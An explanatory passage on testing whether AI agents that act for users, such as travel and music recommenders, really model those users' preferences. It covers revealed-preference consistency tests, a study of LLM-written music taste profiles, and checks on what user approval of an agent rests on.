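A builder can also test an agent for contradictions without knowing what the user wants. Economists usually do this with the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), which requires that someone who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. An agent might break this rule just because it misread the list of options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an economics paper on political polarisation. The agent recommends one from a political science journal, because it interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does.

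Their own test allows for such misreadings. It assumes only that if an agent considers an option on a short list, it also considers that option on any longer list that includes the short one. Suppose a travel agent makes these four recommendations:

| Flights on offer | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| B, C | B |
| A, B, C | A |
| A, D | A |
| A, B, D | B |

The agent picked B from the first list, so it must have considered B on the second, where it picked A. It therefore ranks A above B. By the same reasoning, the last two lists show that it ranks B above A. No permitted misreading can explain both rankings. Kops and Tsakas prove that if an agent's recommendations contain no cycle like this one, or a longer one among more options, then some fixed ranking and some pattern of misreading can explain them all.

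Passing the test doesn't show that the agent shares its user's preferences. An agent whose search leaves out trains can recommend flights that suit the traveller every time, whether it would rank trains first or last. The traveller will find out how it ranks them only when somebody fixes the search. The builder should check that the agent considers each kind of option before trusting its record of good recommendations.

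### Recognising yourself in a profile

People's ratings of a profile are weak evidence that it will work. The music study that Arustashvili and Balog cite is *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, by Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025). They asked 64 employees of Deezer, a music streaming service, to rate how well 17 short profiles, shown in random order, matched their taste. Language models had written 12 of the profiles from each employee's listening history, and the other five described other people.

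Participants rated their own profiles higher than other people's, so they weren't accepting just anything. But their ratings depended on which model wrote the profile, and there was no detectable difference between profiles based on a month of listening and those based on a year. Llama's profiles scored highest, possibly because they often named artists and songs, which some participants liked. Other participants complained that profiles invented song titles or omitted music, such as reggae, that they loved.

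Sguerra and colleagues then used the profiles to recommend music. For each person, a program had to pick out ten songs the person had played from a list that also included 1,000 they had not. Profiles that people rated higher led to only slightly better recommendations, and for profiles written by DeepSeek's model, they found no link. People with mainstream tastes got better recommendations but didn't rate their profiles any higher. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Still, a builder who picked the profile that users liked best could easily pick one that leads to worse recommendations.

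Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender. That might raise both scores, but users would be approving a text that no longer determines their recommendations.

### A test of approval

The following checks can help a builder find out what a user's approval is based on. Researchers have tried some of them, while others are proposals.

| Check | Status |
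|---|---|
| Mix in another person's profile | Sguerra and colleagues tried it with music profiles |
| Show the agent's failures before asking | Lee and colleagues showed participants where their models disagreed with them in the food donation study; Fell proposes making limits clearer |
| Ask for approval again later | A proposal |
| Check whether the person moved towards the agent | Fell saw it happen in interviews; a comparison with a control group is a proposal |

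*Another person's profile.* The builder should compare the ratings that users give their own profile and a stranger's. If they give their own 6.1 out of 7 and the stranger's 5.6, most of their approval is for statements that would suit almost anyone. The 88.5% acceptance rate for Instagram's list of interests would mean more if the list had included a few interests from strangers' lists. The test is harder, and more informative, if the stranger is similar to the user, for instance another parent who flies on a tight budget. The stranger has to agree to this, since their profile may contain private details. If they don't agree, the builder can invent a profile.

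Before asking for approval, the builder shows the user several held-out choices that the agent got wrong, along with its overall score and the baseline. A traveller might be told, "We correctly predicted 37 of your 50 choices. Without your profile, we would have predicted 33. We were wrong most often about overnight layovers." To measure the effect on approval, a builder could show the failures to a random half of users. If approval is much lower in that half, the other users probably thought the agent was more accurate than it is when they approved it.

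Fell asked participants for their views on the agents at the end of the interview and again in the follow-up survey, but they still hadn't seen how their agents handled the new scenarios. It would be more useful to ask again after a month of real decisions, when users' pride in having built something has had time to fade. The builder should use the same wording and include users who have stopped using the agent, since they are likely to be the least satisfied.

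*Movement towards the agent.* Some of Fell's participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. To detect this, the builder records users' answers before they see the agent's and asks the same questions again two weeks later. A random half of users never see the agent's answers. This control group is needed because people change many answers anyway, and when a user and an agent disagree on a question with only two possible answers, any change of mind will look like movement towards the agent.

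Suppose users who saw the agent's answers switched to them in 28% of the cases where they had disagreed, compared with 18% in the control group (the figures are invented). If the agent originally matched 71% of users' choices, the 10-point difference in switching would raise its match rate to about 74% with no improvement in the model. That increase of about 3 points is as large as the difference between prompts and past choices in the lottery experiment. Held-out choices should therefore be ones the user made before seeing any of the agent's answers.

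Users can be right to move towards the agent's view. One participant opposed automatic control of appliances until the agent's answer helped them realise that they objected only to other people having control and were happy to use smart controls themselves. To tell whether users learned something or were merely persuaded, the builder could give some of them an equally well-written answer for the opposite side. If users adopt whichever answer they read, the agent is supplying their preference and shouldn't count their agreement as evidence that its model of them is accurate.

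When an agent fails some of these tests, the builder may not need to withdraw it. Fell suggests limiting agents to actions for which they have shown good alignment, or letting users set the limit. Suppose a traveller's agent correctly predicts 45 of 50 flight choices and 31 of 50 hotel choices. Without the profile, it would predict 30 of each. The traveller could reasonably let it book flights but only suggest hotels. Fell's participants preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with their permission, and some expected to give it more freedom as it earned their trust.
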